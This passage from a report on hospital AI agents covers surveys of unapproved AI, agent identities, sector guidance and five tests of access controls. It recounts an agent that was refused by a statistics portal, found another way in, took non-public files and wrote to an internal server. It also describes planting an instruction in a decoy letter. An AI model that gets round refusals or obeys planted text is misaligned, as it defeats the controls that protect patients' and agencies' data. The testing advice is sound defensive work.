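Surveys are the main source on which controls hospitals have in place. *The Agentic AI Trust Gap*, which the access-management company Imprivata published in September 2026, reports a survey of 250 US healthcare leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. The research firm Vanson Bourne conducted the survey, according to *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026). Imprivata has an obvious interest in the answers because it launched a product for managing agents' identities in March 2026 (Imprivata, 2026).

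| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents in production | 28% |
| Agents in pilots or trials | 44% |
| Plan to deploy agents within a year | 21% |
| AI tools or agents deployed without formal IT approval, at least occasionally | 72% |
| Clinical agents use clinicians' delegated identities | 35% |
| Clinical agents use a mixture of delegated identities and service accounts | 46% |
| Clinical agents use service accounts alone | 16% |
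| Fairly confident that they can fully control agents' actions | 86% |
| Existing identity systems are sufficient without changes | 17% |

The 72% figure represents about 180 of the 250 respondents, who reported that their organizations deploy AI without IT approval at least occasionally. A hospital that once found an unapproved transcription app counts the same as one with dozens of unapproved agents, so the figure is not the share of deployments that lacked approval. The headline of TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) leaves out "at least occasionally", which makes the practice sound routine.

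Brinsa (2026) points out in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* that Imprivata's report gives no fieldwork dates, recruitment method, response rate, weighting or questionnaire. In a random sample of this size, the 72% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Without knowing how Vanson Bourne found its respondents, nobody can say how well they represent US hospitals.

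The identity figures matter more for runtime controls. Agents use clinicians' identities to some extent in 81% of these organisations, so many hospitals may struggle to distinguish an agent's orders from a physician's. How serious this is depends on what "delegated" means, which could be a token that names both the agent and the clinician or an agent that logs in with the clinician's password.

The confidence that 86% report is a belief, which doesn't count as evidence under any of the four grades. It also seems hard to reconcile with the 17% who think their identity systems need no changes. Brinsa suspects that many of the organisations haven't looked, but the two questions measure different things, so the answers can't prove it.

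Appointing a chief AI officer doesn't seem to close the gap. Where a chief AI officer oversees strategy, 73% of respondents reported unapproved deployments, compared with 54% under a chief information officer and 44% under a chief information security officer. Imprivata suggests that dedicated AI leaders may find more of the unapproved deployments that already existed. Hospitals with a chief AI officer may also use more AI.

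Surveys differ on how common agents are. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* describes research, published in January 2026, in which only 3% of respondents had agents in live workflows and 43% were running pilots. The pilot figure is almost the same as Imprivata's. Growth over the year may explain some of the difference in live use, but the surveys also questioned different people, and a security manager may call something an agent that an executive wouldn't.

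The surveys agree more closely that unapproved software is common. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported that 40% of the health professionals and administrators it surveyed had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work, and nearly 20% had used one. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 151 leaders, 70% of whom had found a tool built with AI that handled patient data without the IT department's knowledge. The hospital's policies and settings do not cover such a tool, so none of the four grades applies to it.

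### Guidance for the sector

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the US government on health care security, has published a guide to AI from outside suppliers. Imprivata's *Aligning agentic AI governance with Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) guidance* (2026) reports that the guide calls for extra threat modelling (working out in advance how someone could attack a system) when the AI acts autonomously. A second Imprivata summary (2026) lists least privilege, confirmation for sensitive operations, and continued monitoring and adversarial testing after deployment.

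The second summary also includes a rule that AI should recommend medication changes but not carry them out. Imprivata's wording leaves it unclear whether the rule comes from the council or from Imprivata, which uses both documents to promote its product. The discharge agent would satisfy the rule because it only drafts the potassium order.

A hospital that has already decided to use agents in clinical work will find the council's guide more useful than the five national cyber security agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. The guide also calls for testing after deployment, which goes beyond the first two grades.

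NIST, the US standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorisation and security as priorities. When Maiti wrote in March, NIST had not published guidance on how to implement them. None of this guidance is binding, and a hospital can endorse all of it without changing any settings.

### Why the gaps persist

Old systems are part of the reason. Imprivata notes that many clinical systems predate both agents and modern programming interfaces. A hospital can write a policy that limits the discharge agent to one patient, but a system that uses an HL7 version 2 feed can't enforce that limit until someone builds a connector to do it.

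Login controls for people are also unfinished. Clinicians move between shared workstations all day, and typing a password each time is slow, which tempts them to share sessions. The problems of a shared session also apply to any agent that takes it over. In January 2026, Imprivata published a survey of 206 people at US healthcare organisations, in which 23% expected to adopt passwordless login fully within two years, more than triple the current share. Respondents cited technical integration (57%), clinical acceptance and training (52%) and regulation (51%) as obstacles.

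Several departments often control parts of the same agent. In Imprivata's September survey, 71% of respondents said IT sets agents up, 49% named security, 47% approved self-service and 41% individual departments (respondents could choose more than one answer). For the discharge agent, the pharmacy might own the dosing rule, IT the connector and the billing office the claims account, and each could reasonably assume that another department had tested the stop button.

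Dhar and colleagues cite analyses in which 70% to 80% of healthcare AI pilots never expand beyond the pilot stage, and they warn that these pilots leave orphaned integrations behind. A service account from an abandoned trial may still have permission to read charts, with no project team left to remove it.

Cost affects small hospitals most. Bettelheim reports that rural hospitals and clinics with tight budgets and overworked staff may need AI the most and be especially vulnerable. States are spending federal rural health money on AI, and some, including Utah and Missouri, are also paying attention to risk management and security training. A test copy of the EHR and staff to run drills also cost money, and their benefits aren't visible on an ordinary day.

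Regulators also reward paperwork, because documents are easier to check than running systems. A November 2024 review by the HHS inspector general found that the department's earlier HIPAA audits had assessed only 8 of 180 requirements. None of the eight covered technical safeguards such as access controls and audit logs, so a hospital could have passed even if its audit log recorded nothing.

In 2021, the security researcher Alissa Knight used a single patient's login to reach more than four million patient and clinician records through live FHIR services. The flaws were in applications and in the systems of data companies that had collected records from many providers. She found none in the EHR vendors' own systems. FHIR and SMART already offered ways to limit access to one patient, but the companies hadn't enforced the limit on their servers. Her results are five years old and don't measure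 today's servers, but the mistake is still possible wherever a connector copies records into its own database.

### Tests that reveal a gap

Five tests can show whether a specified control has been implemented. Someone outside the team that built the agent should run each test, using the agent's real account and fictional patients.

| Test | Passing result | A gap it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden read | Every route refuses, and the log records each attempt | The connector blocks a request that the FHIR server allows |
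| Decoy patient record | Staff receive an alert soon after any access | An agent that nobody registered |
| Timed revocation | Access ends within the promised time | A server that accepts revoked tokens |
| Restore drill | Staff reverse the agent's changes and keep everyone else's | An undo plan that deletes a nurse's note |
| Log reconstruction | An outsider can explain what happened | Logs that don't share a task identifier |

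To check that forbidden reads are blocked, the tester requests data the discharge agent should never see, such as another patient's potassium result or a psychiatric note. The tester has to send the request by every route the agent could use, including the connector, the FHIR server and the EHR's screens. Each time, the tester should also make one permitted request, because a server that is down returns no data and would seem to pass. The contents of a reply matter more than its status code, since some servers return a success code with an empty list.

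A system can pass a test of its refusals on one route and still leave another route open, as an incident in Australia shows. Brinsa recounts that in June 2026 a government statistics portal repeatedly refused requests from an OpenAI research agent studying public spending on medicines. The agent found another way in, retrieved non-public files and, according to the agency that runs the portal, wrote records to an internal server.

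Decoy records, the fictional charts that staff use to time their response to improper access, are more useful if each contains a unique value, such as an invented phone number. Security staff can then search the connector's logs, the model traces and outgoing traffic for that value. If it appears in the files of an application unknown to IT, the hospital has found an unapproved tool.

Staff shouldn't label the decoy chart as a test, because an agent can read the label and may behave differently. The pharmacy, billing and reporting systems need a separate list of decoys, because the hospital might otherwise prepare drugs for a fictional patient or bill an insurer for one. Staff can also put a harmless instruction in a decoy letter, such as a request to read a second decoy chart. If someone then asks the agent to summarise the letter and it opens the second chart, the hospital knows that the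 model followed the planted instruction and that the agent's permissions were too broad.

**Timed revocation.** The tester has the agent's account read a decoy chart every five seconds, revokes its token and waits for the first refusal. In this invented result, the token dates from 13:42 and lasts an hour:

```
14:00:00  Security staff revoke the token
14:00:05  Read of decoy chart   allowed
14:00:10  Read of decoy chart   allowed
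   ...
14:41:55  Read of decoy chart   allowed
14:42:00  Read of decoy chart   refused: token expired
```

The revocation had no effect on this server, and the account kept its access for almost 42 minutes, until the token expired. Someone reading a policy that promises "immediate revocation" could not have discovered this.

The same test should cover writes and queued work. In a test copy that can't reach real patients, the tester queues a fictional appointment message, revokes the token, and checks whether the message still goes out. After an incident like the one at Maiti's company, staff should also check whether the old keys still work, since deleting a key from a file doesn't revoke it.

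In a restore drill, the tester works in a test copy and has the agent's account enter a potassium order, a visit and a claim under the wrong patient. A nurse and a clerk then make ordinary changes to the same records before anyone announces the error. The staff who would handle a real incident follow the hospital's procedure while an observer times how long they take to reach the ward. The observer then counts how many of the agent's entries remain and how many legitimate changes have been lost.

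The drill should include a lost reply, such as a cancellation that the pharmacy system accepts but never confirms. Staff fail this part if they mark the order as cancelled without checking, even if the order is gone. The observer also has to inspect the records, because a system can acknowledge a change without saving it, as one benchmark's simulated orders showed.

To test log reconstruction, the tester picks 20 finished tasks and gives the logs to someone who had no part in them. That person has to answer the same seven questions as the investigators of the potassium order. Fictional tasks are easier to score because the tester already knows the answers. Real tasks show whether the logs are good enough to answer the questions from in ordinary work, including handovers between agents and orders that a physician edited before signing.

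Twenty successes would still be modest evidence, because the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. One failure can be more informative. If the investigator can't tell for one order whether the physician or the agent chose the dose, every order sent by that route has the same defect.

A hospital should repeat the tests whenever the model, the connector or the EHR changes, and keep the raw results with their dates. A small hospital can start by testing whether the agent can read records it is forbidden to read, and how long it takes for revoked access to stop working. These tests need only a fictional patient, the agent's account and a clock. A hospital can't inspect the connector of a vendor's built-in agent, but the contract can require the vendor to allow these tests and to share the results of the vendor's own tests.
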